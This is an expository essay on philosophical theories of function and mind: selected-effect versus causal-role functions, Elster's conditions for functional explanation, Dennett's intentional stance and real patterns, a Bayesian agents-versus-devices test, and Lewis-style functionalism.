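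According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christie and colleagues questioned in 2022 whether selected effects explain why traits exist. They argued that evolution is often too complicated for this, particularly when a trait's benefit depends on how common it is. If every plover on a beach trailed a wing, for instance, foxes might learn to ignore the bird and search the ground. The display would then become less useful as it spread, and the fact that it leads predators away would only partly explain how many birds display. Samir Okasha replied that the problem may be less severe if such populations usually settle into a stable balance. Garson replied that we often need to cite what a trait contributed to fitness even when the full explanation is more complicated. This seems a good answer to why any plovers display, but a weaker one to why some do and others don't.

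### How a system works

Cummins drew a different conclusion from the problem about hearts. He thought philosophers were wrong to assume that a thing's function explains why it is there. The heart's pumping instead explains how the animal circulates its blood.

He compares this to explaining how an assembly line makes its product. The line can make it because each worker or machine can do a simpler task and the tasks are organised in the right way. A worker can do many things, such as whistle, but his function on the line is whatever we cite to explain what the whole line can do. More exactly, x has the function of doing F in a system, relative to an analysis of how the system can do G, if x can do F in the system and the analysis adequately explains the system's ability to do G partly by citing x's ability to do F. Philosophers call this a *causal-role function*.

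Cummins also applies the idea to activities. In a recipe, the function of stirring may be to keep the mixture from sticking to the pan. We could analyse the plover's display in the same way. Perhaps calling attracts the fox's attention, trailing a wing makes the bird look easy to catch, and moving slowly keeps the fox close enough to follow. If so, the analysis would explain how a plover gets a fox away from its nest, whatever the display's history.

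The definition may seem to count too many effects as functions. The heart gives the circulatory system's noise its throb, so the definition seems to make producing a throbbing sound one of the heart's functions. Cummins answers that an analysis is more worthwhile if the parts' abilities are much simpler than the ability we want to explain, if they are of a different kind, and if the parts have to be organised in a complicated way. An explanation of how simple brain cells manage to solve logic problems would do well on all three criteria, while an explanation of a big noise as the sum of smaller noises does badly on all of them. Cummins admits that there is no sharp line between analyses that are worthwhile and those that are not.

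Millikan gives another case in which a causal-role function may seem too easy to have. Clouds have a causal-role function in the water cycle because they make rain, which keeps the soil moist so that plants can grow, but clouds have no purpose. A part has a causal-role function only if it can do the thing in question, so a heart that can't pump at all has lost its function rather than failed at it. The parts of a system can even have causal-role functions in producing disease or death.

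These would be serious faults in a theory of what things are for, but Cummins did not offer such a theory. Millikan herself treats his account as a theory of what a thing *functions as*, in the way a rock may function as a paperweight. In this sense, clouds function as rain-makers, and the heart of your accidental double functions as a pump. Several philosophers, including Millikan and Godfrey-Smith, accept that biology has a place for both notions of function.

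Both notions of function seem legitimate, because they answer different questions. A selected-effect function can explain why plovers have a broken-wing display, and a causal-role function can explain how the display gets rid of a fox. The answers can also differ. Feathers may have spread at first because they attracted mates, and later because they kept animals warm or helped them to fly. Someone studying how a bird flies needs to know what its feathers do now, and Cummins points out that wings would still enable pigeons to fly even if flying no longer helped them to survive. Palaeontologists often have to rely on causal-role functions because, as Ron Amundson and George Lauder argued, they can seldom find out what selection favoured in an extinct animal, but they can work out from its fossils what its parts could do.

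### Selection within one lifetime

Some behaviours acquire their function within an animal's lifetime rather than through natural selection over many generations. A hungry cat shut in a box that opens when it presses a latch will scratch, bite and push until it happens to press the latch. After a number of trials, it presses the latch as soon as it is in the box. It does so because this has opened the box before, though none of its ancestors ever saw a latch.

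In 2017 Garson proposed a generalised selected-effects theory that covers such cases. On this theory, selection needn't involve reproduction. It can be *differential retention*, in which some items last while others disappear because of differences in what they do. The cat keeps one way of pushing at the box and drops the rest. Similarly, if a growing brain forms more connections between nerve cells than it keeps, and one survives at the expense of its neighbours because of the signals it carries, then carrying those signals is its function.

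This extension could easily cover too many cases. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, for example, but their hardness does not have the function of preserving them. Garson therefore requires that the items belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, as competing nerve connections do and pebbles generally do not.

The theory makes functions much more common in behaviour, since animals learn a great deal by trial and error. It might also cover the training of a language model. The definition doesn't require the learner to have a purpose. The cat probably wants to get out of the box, and that desire may help to explain how it learns. But to show that pressing the latch has the function of opening the box, we need to know only that the cat kept pressing it because the box opened.

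### The rain ceremony

Sociologists and anthropologists also explain customs by their functions. A well-known example concerns the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona, who hold ceremonies to bring rain. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that the ceremonies periodically bring the group's scattered members together in a common activity, which may strengthen their sense of being one people. He objected that calling the ceremonies superstitious only names the behaviour and does not explain it.

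Merton called this a *latent function*, meaning a useful consequence that the participants neither intend nor recognise. A *manifest function* is one that they both intend and recognise. The participants are trying to bring rain, but if functions are consequences, rain can't be the manifest function of the ceremonies, because the ceremonies don't produce it. The participants' purpose belongs in a reasons explanation, which can be true even though they don't achieve that purpose.

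Merton's observation shows at most that the Hopi ceremonies have a useful effect. It doesn't show that this effect, their latent function, explains why the Hopi hold them. Similarly, discovering that stripes repel flies doesn't show that flies had anything to do with the evolution of stripes. According to Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, an effect explains a pattern of behaviour in a group as its function only if the following conditions hold.

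1. The behaviour has the effect.
2. The effect is good for the group.
3. The people who produce the behaviour do not intend the effect.
4. The members of the group do not recognise the effect, or at least do not recognise that the behaviour causes it.
5. The effect maintains the behaviour through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

The third and fourth conditions exclude cases that a reasons explanation would cover, in which people keep up a custom because they know what it does for them. The fifth condition, the feedback loop, is the important one. Elster complained that social scientists often find a hidden benefit and assume the loop exists.

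Two different mechanisms could produce a loop of this kind among the Hopi. People might come home from the ceremonies feeling closer to their neighbours, and so be keener to go the next time, without knowing why. In that case, people who felt no closer should be less likely to return. Or villages that gave up the ceremonies might have broken up, leaving only villages that kept them. Villages without ceremonies should then have broken up more often.

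Elster discussed an example from economics in which we can at least see how the loop would work. A firm sets its prices by a rule of thumb that happens to bring in high profits, though nobody at the firm knows the rule is responsible. Firms with good rules grow and buy up their rivals, while firms with bad rules go bankrupt, so the good rules spread. Whether this happens often depends on how fast the weaker firms fail and on whether firms keep their rules for long enough.

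Feedback is not enough by itself. The leak in Boorse's hose has an effect that keeps the leak going but benefits nobody. A feedback loop also doesn't explain how a behaviour began. Presumably the first people to hold a rain ceremony wanted rain, and any effect on the unity of the group came afterwards. If Merton's latent function explains anything, it explains why the ceremonies have lasted through many dry years.

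G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history, thought that Elster demanded too much. Cohen agreed that there must be some mechanism by which a useful effect sustains a behaviour, but he argued that we can have good evidence that the usefulness explains the behaviour before we know the mechanism. Suppose that shoe factories grow large wherever large factories would be cheaper to run, and stay small wherever they would not. This would be evidence that the large factories are large because of the savings, even if we did not yet know whether the owners foresaw the savings or the smaller factories went out of business.

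Cohen's view also offers a different way to avoid backwards causation. The fact that a factory *would* save money if it were large explains its growth, rather than the money it saves once it is large. That fact holds before the factory grows.

Elster replied that such a pattern could have another cause. Suppose rain ceremonies are common among people who live scattered over a wide area and therefore most need something to unite them. Cohen might take this as evidence that the ceremonies exist because they unite people. But a dry climate might both scatter people, because food is sparse, and make them anxious for rain. The ceremonies would then appear where they are most useful, even though their usefulness neither produced nor preserved them.

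Cohen seems right that we needn't know the mechanism first. People had good evidence that willow bark relieves pain long before anyone knew how. But Elster's point means that the evidence must rule out common causes, and finding a plausible mechanism is one of the best ways to do that. For the Hopi, we would want to compare groups in equally dry country to see whether the more scattered ones hold more ceremonies or keep them up longer. Calling the ceremonies superstition doesn't explain why they have lasted. Merton's observation gives us a hypothesis about that, but falls well short of the evidence needed to support it.

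### One act on one occasion

Functional explanations concern types of behaviour, such as the broken-wing display or the rain ceremony. What can we learn from them about a particular bird or dancer?

Elliott Sober argued that natural selection explains facts about populations, not individuals. Suppose a school admits only children who can already read. The policy explains why all its pupils can read, but not why any one of them can. Cummins had made a similar point about the *contractile vacuole*, a structure that pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species also have the vacuole, although their problem is too little water. He concluded that an organism's genetic plan produces the vacuole, whatever the vacuole does there. Selection can remove bad plans from the population but cannot change them.

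Neander disagreed, holding that selection helps to create new traits as well as filter them. When selection makes a slightly better heart common, more animals have a heart that a further mutation can improve, so selection affects which individuals come to exist later. Capraru instead looks at a single line of descent. Your heart exists partly because your ancestors' hearts kept them alive long enough to have children, and this is true whatever was happening in the rest of the population.

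Even if Neander and Capraru are right, they have explained only why an individual *has* a trait, not why it behaves as it does at a given moment. Radford's lapwing, for example, ran out and trailed a wing in front of a sheep. If the display's function is to lead intruders away from the nest, that helps to explain why lapwings have the display. But the sheep ignored it, so that effect never happened on this occasion. The function would also have been the same if the bird had run out earlier or stayed on its nest. To explain why it ran out just then, we need to know what it saw, what state it was in and perhaps what it wanted.

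The same goes for people. One man may take part in a rain ceremony because he wants rain, and another because his brother will be there. The ceremony may persist because it unites the group, even if neither man has ever thought about this. So if the first man says he is dancing for rain, a sociologist's discovery of this latent function does not by itself give us a reason to doubt him.

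## The intentional stance

A man who dances because he wants rain has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) approached the question of what it takes to have beliefs and desires by looking at what we use such descriptions for, which is mainly to predict behaviour. He called something an *intentional system* if we can at least sometimes explain and predict what it does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His main example was a chess-playing computer.

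### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you are playing against the computer and want to know its next move. Dennett describes three strategies, which he calls *stances*.

From the *physical stance*, you use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to predict its move. You would have to trace the effects of each keystroke through every circuit until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in practice. The physical stance is useful for simpler predictions, such as that the machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

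From the *design stance*, you assume that the machine's parts perform their functions. If you have the program, you can work out the reply by following its instructions, without knowing what the circuits are made of. Similarly, Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. But a player could predict the machine's moves by treating it as a rational opponent, which is called taking the *intentional stance*. This kind of prediction has four steps.

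1. Decide what goals the machine has (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and how much weight each carries.
2. Set out the constraints, which are the rules and the position on the board.
3. Decide what information the machine has, including any misinformation. It may, for instance, have information about your weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.
4. Work out which move would best serve those goals, given the constraints and the information, and predict that move.

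If your queen is undefended in the path of a chess computer's rook, you predict that the computer will take the queen. You would change your prediction if you saw that the capture let you force checkmate and thought the computer could see this too. You can make these predictions without knowing anything about the computer's program.

| Stance | What you assume | How the prediction can fail |
|---|---|---|
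| Physical | You know the machine's state and the relevant laws | You have the state wrong, or the calculation is too long to finish |
| Design | Every part does its job | A part breaks |
| Intentional | Every part does its job, and the design is good enough to find the best move | A part breaks, or the program has a weakness, such as never looking more than three moves ahead |

An intentional prediction can also fail because you ascribed the wrong goals or information, because several moves are equally good, or because the computer is better than you at finding the best one. To predict a blunder caused by a weakness in the program, you have to leave the intentional stance and look at the program. If a chip has burnt out, you need physics instead. Dennett thinks we can change stances freely as our purposes change. The same person might take the intentional stance to play against the computer,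 the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

The assumption of rationality is essential to the intentional stance. In another of Dennett's examples, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. We predict that the mouse will go to the cheese by ascribing to it beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid the cat. We also have to assume that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. If it could have them and still be as likely to walk up to the cat as to the cheese, ascribing them wouldn't help us predict what it will do. Rationality in this sense doesn't require the mouse to deliberate or to be conscious.

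Dennett's rule is to ascribe the beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation. For desires, we start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever the system believes will help it get them. For beliefs, we start with the truths that matter to those desires and that the system has been in a position to learn. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the system came to hold it, such as a lie from someone who seemed trustworthy, and that explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs.

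### Functions and designers

The design stance already relies on functions, and it is not obvious which kind. To predict what a working radio will do, it is enough to know what each part can do and how the parts fit together, so causal-role functions would serve. But Dennett also says that design-stance predictions fail when a part malfunctions. Causal-role functions do not allow for malfunction, because we need some standard of what a part is for to call it broken.

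Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, argue that Dennett conflates two stances. In the *teleological design stance*, we assume that a thing and its parts have purposes, but assume nothing about where the purposes came from. In the *intentional designer stance*, we also assume that a rational designer gave the thing its purposes, so we take the intentional stance towards the designer.

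Dennett's examples support both readings. According to Vermaas and colleagues, he argues that a designer's intentions are irrelevant when someone uses an old iron as a doorstop or a mainframe computer as a boat anchor. But when he predicts the chess computer's behaviour from how it was designed, he seems to have its programmers in mind, and he often writes as if evolution were a designer.

Dennett usually presents the design stance as less demanding than the intentional stance, and as what we fall back on when a system proves irrational. This makes sense for the teleological version of the design stance. But if the design stance included a rational designer, someone who stopped treating a computer as rational would have to start treating its programmer as rational instead.

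Lynne Rudder Baker raised a related problem in 1987. According to Vermaas and colleagues, she argued that an artefact malfunctions only relative to what its designers or users intended. If organisms malfunction in the same way, the design stance towards them depends on someone's intentions, which conflicts with Dennett's view that their designs evolved by natural selection. If organisms malfunction regardless of anyone's intentions, they differ from artefacts, and Dennett cannot treat the two in the same way.

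It seems best to give up the uniform treatment. A diseased heart fails to perform its selected-effect function, whereas a broken clock fails to do what someone made or bought it for. We can make the same kind of prediction about both, even though the standard for failure has a different source in each.

### From a useful strategy to a real pattern

In 1971 Dennett thought it misplaced to ask whether a chess computer really believes that its opponent's queen is undefended. His definition of an intentional system requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the system helps us predict its behaviour. Our predictions would be the same if we called the beliefs "belief-analogues" instead. For Dennett, taking the intentional stance is therefore a practical decision, and not "intrinsically right or wrong".

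This seems to make having beliefs depend on the observer. Robert Nozick illustrated the difficulty by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from physics alone. They would have no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than an engineer has to ascribe them to a thermostat. Would we then have no beliefs from their point of view?

In 1981 Dennett answered that the decision to take the intentional stance is free, but whether the stance works is an objective fact. He now held that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He or someone else could have placed the same order with countless different movements, and the market would have reacted in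 the same way. Martians who did not see this would be missing something real, even though they predicted everything that happened.

The strategy also seems to work for a lectern. If we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would not move and made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so we gained no power to predict anything.

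In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more exact account of what it is for a pattern to exist. He considers pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows a row of black squares. A printing process then changes some dots at random. We can describe any such picture with a *bit map*, which lists the colour of every dot and takes one bit (a single yes or no) per dot, or 900 bits. Alternatively, we can state the rule for the squares and list the exceptions.

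Suppose stating the rule takes 100 bits. Naming one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 things. A picture with nine wrong dots then takes 100 + (9 × 10) = 190 bits, which is far fewer than 900. With 80 wrong dots the description takes 900 bits, so there is no saving.

If a quarter of the dots are wrong, as in one of Dennett's pictures, listing the 225 exceptions one by one brings the total to 2,350 bits. We could specify them more efficiently by numbering the possible sets of exceptions and sending the number of the right one. There are about 2<sup>725</sup> ways to choose 225 dots from 900, so this takes about 725 bits. Adding the rule gives 825 bits, still a little shorter than the bit map. But if half the dots are wrong, the exceptions alone take about 895 bits, and adding the rule makes the description longer than the bit map.

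On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He applies this to beliefs using the Game of Life, a grid invented by the mathematician John Conway. Every cell in the grid is on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. These rules are the world's entire physics, yet one could in principle build a chess computer in it, covering roughly ten trillion cells. Predicting the computer's behaviour from the physical stance would mean calculating the state of these cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, while predicting it from the intentional stance would mean thinking about White's best move.

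This saving is enormous, but it differs somewhat from the saving with the dots. The rule and its exceptions reproduce the picture exactly, whereas someone who predicts the best move ignores most of what happens in the grid and is sometimes wrong about the move. Dennett accepts this. We often prefer a simple pattern with many errors to a complicated one with few, and which we prefer depends on what we need. So his later view keeps some of the pragmatism of 1971, in that our interests affect which real patterns we use, although they don't make those patterns real.

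Dennett concludes from this that there may be no further fact about which of two conflicting interpretations describes a person's real beliefs. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Their predictions usually agree, and over the years they do about equally well, but they sometimes disagree about important matters, including whether she will kill herself. Even if one of them is right about that, the other may have been right on other occasions, and neither can find a way to improve his interpretation.

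Dennett's indeterminacy arises only if neither of two interpretations predicts someone's behaviour better overall, so it normally leaves intact the distinction between a reason he acted on and a reason he merely had. For example, one person may think that Larry goes to Gus the barber for a haircut, and another that he goes for a soda. Both predict that he will go, but they disagree about what he would do if Gus ran out of soda, so one interpretation will normally predict better than the other.

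### The thermostat

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. He admits that this ascribes too much to it, since a thermostat has no concept of a boiler or of heat. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. But we could add a camera that recognises people shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. The more we add, the fewer other jobs the device could do and the more clearly its internal states concern the temperature of this room. Dennett thinks real belief does not begin at any particular point in this process.

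Many people still feel that it is wrong to ascribe beliefs to an ordinary thermostat. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks they have good grounds. We can describe everything the thermostat does by saying that its switch closes whenever the temperature falls below a certain point, so saying that it wants the room warmer adds nothing. Under the *unity condition* Bennett proposes, we may ascribe beliefs and desires only if doing so unites behaviours that no single mechanism unites.

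A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. It gets food this way, but one rule connecting a stimulus to a movement covers every case, so we don't need to say that it wants food. Another animal might run after one meal, climb a tree for the next and swim for a third, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. Each episode may have a physiological explanation, but according to Bennett, the episodes have only one thing in common, which is that the animal does something likely to get it food.

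We can also use the condition to decide what evidence to look for. In an earlier paper, *Cognitive ethology*, Jonathan Bennett (1983) considers an animal that makes a certain movement whenever it smells a leopard, and usually escapes as a result. To find out whether it is trying to avoid leopards or merely responding to a smell, we should give it other evidence of a leopard, such as a sound, and arrange cases in which its usual movement would not help it escape. It may need several trials to learn what the new evidence means. If it then does whatever will get it away from the leopard, the hypothesis that it is trying to avoid leopards covers cases that the rule linking its movement to the smell does not.

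Bennett gives two possible reasons to expect an animal that has run, climbed and swum for food to dig for it too, even if we have never seen it dig. Natural selection may have preserved many mechanisms in the animal's ancestors because they all brought food, in which case the animal may well have another such mechanism. Or the animal may learn from results, in which case it has probably learned to dig if digging has worked. So facts about selection can support a prediction based on the animal's goals, even though the function of its behaviour is not one of those goals.

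The unity condition seems to improve on Dennett's account in a way that he could accept. Bennett quotes him as saying that confirming a "much too simple mechanical explanation" would count against an intentional one. The chess computer satisfies the condition, because the positions in which it can win a queen share no arrangement of pieces, and the moves that win the queen share no pattern either. But a machine that looked up each move in a gigantic table might also satisfy it, as might a puppet under skilful remote control, and many philosophers think that neither would have a mind.

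### People who reason badly

Stephen Stich objected that people are not rational enough to fit Dennett's theory. They contradict themselves and draw invalid conclusions, yet we still ascribe beliefs to them. Suppose a shopper buys things for £17 and £8, forgets to carry the one when he adds up, and hands over £15. We would naturally say that he believes he owes £15. But he also believes that the prices are £17 and £8, and a perfectly rational person who believed that would conclude that he owes £25.

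The intentional stance can still work when someone's beliefs are false, because we predict that they will do what makes sense given what they believe. Dennett imagines training a man to press a button under the longer of two pictures, then showing him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. We would expect him to press the button under the line that looks longer, because he believes it is longer.

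The shopper's mistake is in his reasoning. Dennett's general reply is that we start by assuming someone is perfectly rational and lower our estimate as we learn about their limitations. But when people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. He compares looking for one to asking for the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier.

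Dennett uses an analogy to argue against simply allowing believers a certain number of mistakes. Suppose we discovered that poor chess players make an average of three illegal moves per game without noticing. We would still say they were trying to follow the ordinary rules and failing, not that they were playing a different game in which three illegal moves are allowed. Similarly, someone who contradicts himself is still subject to the standard of consistency. To explain why he fell short of it, we have to look at how he functions rather than at what he ought to believe.

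This is convincing about the standard, but it does not show that there is no fact about what the shopper believes. He says he owes £15, hands over £15 and would be surprised if the cashier asked for more. It is much more natural to say that he has a definite belief and that we need the design stance only to explain how he came by it. If so, Stich is right that our everyday explanations of people go beyond the assumption of rationality. But we can identify the shopper's mistaken belief only because so much else he does makes sense, such as paying what he thinks he owes for things he wants.

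### Prediction and explanation

We can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Perhaps ascribing beliefs and desires likewise helps us to predict behaviour without explaining it.

Dennett concedes part of this. He predicts that if you asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would expect the same of Martian mathematicians, so we can't learn from the prediction how humans multiply. He concludes that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology" because it presupposes rationality, which psychologists need to explain. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another has taken out what Dennett calls a loan of intelligence, since something must understand the message. The theorist still has to explain that understanding by showing how parts that understand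 nothing could do the job.

However, something can explain an event even if we cannot yet explain that thing itself. Dennett later denied that his view leaves beliefs without causal powers. He imagines a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will come to believe that there is free food inside. Changing the lettering will make less difference than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean. So to find out what attracts the crowd, we should look at what people believe.

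Dennett goes too far when he says that finding such a predictive pattern is already finding a causal power, since the barometer also belongs to a predictive pattern. But he adds that we can test for a causal power by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. Pushing the barometer's needle down doesn't bring a storm, but changing what people believe about the lunch does change the crowd. This effect is good evidence that beliefs explain behaviour, and stronger evidence than successful prediction alone.

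### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two hypotheses about a system whose inputs and outputs we can observe. If it is a *device*, it follows some rule that connects inputs to outputs. If it is an *agent*, it chooses outputs that serve some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. They give the two hypotheses equal probability at the start and then apply Bayes' rule:

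P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)

Here M<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have, and M<sub>d</sub> is the probability of that behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

In a simplified case, a robot is in a room with four balloons. We watch it make six moves, each up, down, left or right. Each is the best move for reaching the blue balloon but not for reaching any of the others. Suppose that, if the robot is an agent, it is equally likely to want any of the four balloons and makes the best move nine times in ten. The probability of what we saw, if it is an agent, is then about ¼ × 0.9<sup>6</sup> = 0.133.

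If the robot is a device, we assume that for each view it can have of the room, it has a favourite move that it makes nine times in ten, and that each of the four moves is equally likely to be the favourite. If the robot had the same view all six times and always moved left, left has to be the favourite for only that view, and the probability is again ¼ × 0.9<sup>6</sup>. But if it had six different views, each with its own favourite, each move has a probability of ¼, and the probability of all six falls to (¼)<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.0002.

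| Different views during the six moves | If an agent | If a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.133 | 0.133 | 50% |
| Two, with three moves each | 0.133 | 0.033 | 80% |
| Six | 0.133 | 0.0002 | 99.8% |

This is Bennett's unity condition in numerical form. The goal is worth mentioning when it replaces many separate rules. When it replaces only one, the two hypotheses tie, and Bennett would choose the mechanism because it is more basic. Orseau and colleagues similarly treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. By contrast, part of the go-playing program AlphaGo is a network that only reacts to the position on the board. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, but it is easy to say that the network wants to win at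 go.

Their own experiments used a triangle on a grid with four balloons and walls. A device could respond to what was in front of it and to its last move, which allows about 10<sup>14</sup> sets of rules. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. On one run the triangle took 66 moves to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, but the odds in favour of an agent were still nearly 100,000 to 1.

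The calculation is closely related to Dennett's test for real patterns, because the more probable a hypothesis makes some behaviour, the fewer bits we need to record it. Writing down 66 moves in four possible directions takes 132 bits. The probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report imply that the device hypothesis reduces this to about 121 bits and the agent hypothesis to about 104. But when the triangle made 100 random moves, which take 200 bits to write down, recording them took about 204 bits under the device hypothesis and about 208 under the agent hypothesis. Neither hypothesis captured any pattern in these moves, but the formula still gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, because it only compares the two hypotheses with each other.

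The result also depends on which goals we consider. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent hypothesis was much better than the device hypothesis if an agent could change its goal, but worse if it had to keep the same goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

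We also can't infer from the probability what made the triangle move. The experimenters could steer it along any path, so it could look like an agent without having any goal of its own. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a different definition, taken from Kenton and colleagues, that may work better here. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would act differently on learning that its actions had different effects. The balloons in the experiments did not move. If we moved the blue balloon in full view of the triangle and the triangle kept going to the old place, we would have reason to doubt that it had been after the balloon.

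## Functionalism: mental states as causal roles

The triangle that went straight to a balloon looked as if it wanted the balloon, though it may have had no internal state that works as a want does in a person. *Functionalists* think that wanting something requires such a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), they hold that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in the system it belongs to, whatever it is made of. That role is its causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. So a creature wants food only if it has a state that plays the causal role of wanting food, however well we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants food.

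### A machine with two states

Philosophers often explain functionalism with a vending machine. Ned Block's *What Is Functionalism?* (2007) describes one that takes nickels and dimes. If a Coke costs ten cents, the machine needs two states, S1 and S2.

| | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| You insert a nickel (5 cents) | It gives nothing and goes into S2 | It gives a Coke and goes into S1 |
| You insert a dime (10 cents) | It gives a Coke and stays in S1 | It gives a Coke and a nickel and goes into S1 |

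A nickel gets you nothing when the machine is in S1 and a Coke when it is in S2, so the response depends on the machine's state as well as on the coin. To be in S2 is just to be in the second of two states that are related to each other, to coins and to Cokes as shown in the table. We could call S2 a memory of having received five cents, but we don't need to. Functionalists claim that a human desire is a state of the same general kind, in a system whose table would be vastly more complicated, though Block points out that none of them thinks a Coke machine wants anything.

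The table describes the *role* of S2. The state that fills this role in a particular machine is its *realiser*. In one machine the realiser may be the position of a lever, in another an electric charge. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*. If desires are like S2, people, octopuses and Martians could all want food although their insides have little in common. Conversely, Block (1996) notes in *What is Functionalism?* that transistors of a single type could fill different roles in different machines.

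A system fills a role only if it goes through a suitable series of changes and would have responded differently to other inputs. Block imagines shouting "one" at a bucket of water, waiting, and shouting "one" again. The bucket is in a slightly different physical condition each time, so we could label the two conditions S1 and S2 and say that the bucket is keeping count. But labels attached afterwards don't show that the bucket would have responded differently if we had shouted something else.

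In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are the states in a table of this kind, with probabilities in place of fixed responses. One difficulty is that the vending machine is in only one state at a time, whereas a man who wants coffee may also believe that it is raining and have a sore foot. Most functionalists now use a method that defines many states together.

### Lewis's long sentence

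Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names used this way, but they follow the story easily. The detective could have begun "There are three people such that the first..." with little difference. Philosophers call this version a *Ramsey sentence*, after Frank Ramsey. If the guests then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum.

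Lewis, an American philosopher, treats our everyday understanding of the mind as a story of this kind. His method has the following steps.

1. Collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour cause one another. A platitude is something everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows.
2. Join them into one long sentence.
3. Replace each name of a mental state with a variable.
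4. Say that there are states that fit the variables.
5. Define each mental state as whatever occupies its place in the sentence.

Suppose that our whole understanding of the mind were this: rain in front of your eyes causes the belief that it is raining, a soaking causes the desire to keep dry, and the belief and the desire together cause you to pick up an umbrella. The Ramsey sentence would be:

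∃x∃y (rain in front of your eyes causes x, *and* a soaking causes y, *and* x and y together cause you to pick up an umbrella)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The sentence contains no mental terms, so we can use it to say what they mean. You believe that it is raining if you have a state that fits x, and you want to keep dry if you have one that fits y. More generally, if T is a theory that mentions n mental states, a person has the i-th of them if and only if:

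∃x<sub>1</sub>…∃x<sub>n</sub> [T(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) *and* the person has x<sub>i</sub>]

Earlier philosophers, the *behaviourists*, had tried to define each mental state by behaviour alone. On a simple version, believing that it is raining is a tendency to pick up an umbrella. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who expects rain and leaves his umbrella at home because he likes singing in it. What he does depends on what he wants as well as what he believes. Lewis's definition allows for this without circularity because it defines the belief and the desire together. Functionalists also hold that mental states such as beliefs and desires cause behaviour, as Davidson's account of reasons requires. The behaviourist Gilbert Ryle thought instead that ascribing a mental state to someone means only that they would behave in certain ways, just as calling a glass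 brittle means only that it breaks easily.

Lewis also has a new answer to the puzzle of how reasons explanations can work without mentioning any laws. Davidson thought the relevant laws might belong to physics. Lewis thinks ascribing a mental state already implies them. Larry can want a haircut only if one of his states fills the role of wanting one, and a state can do that only if it is connected with behaviour in a regular way.

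The platitudes needn't all be true. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, he is still talking about Peacock. Lewis therefore requires only that our states fit most of the platitudes. Other functionalists, *psychofunctionalists*, would replace the platitudes with the findings of scientific psychology. But the more detail a theory includes, the fewer people share any given mental state. If a stubbed toe makes you say "damn" and me say "darn", a sufficiently detailed theory implies that we have different pains. Block and Jerry Fodor raised this problem. There is still no agreed way to decide which details to leave out.

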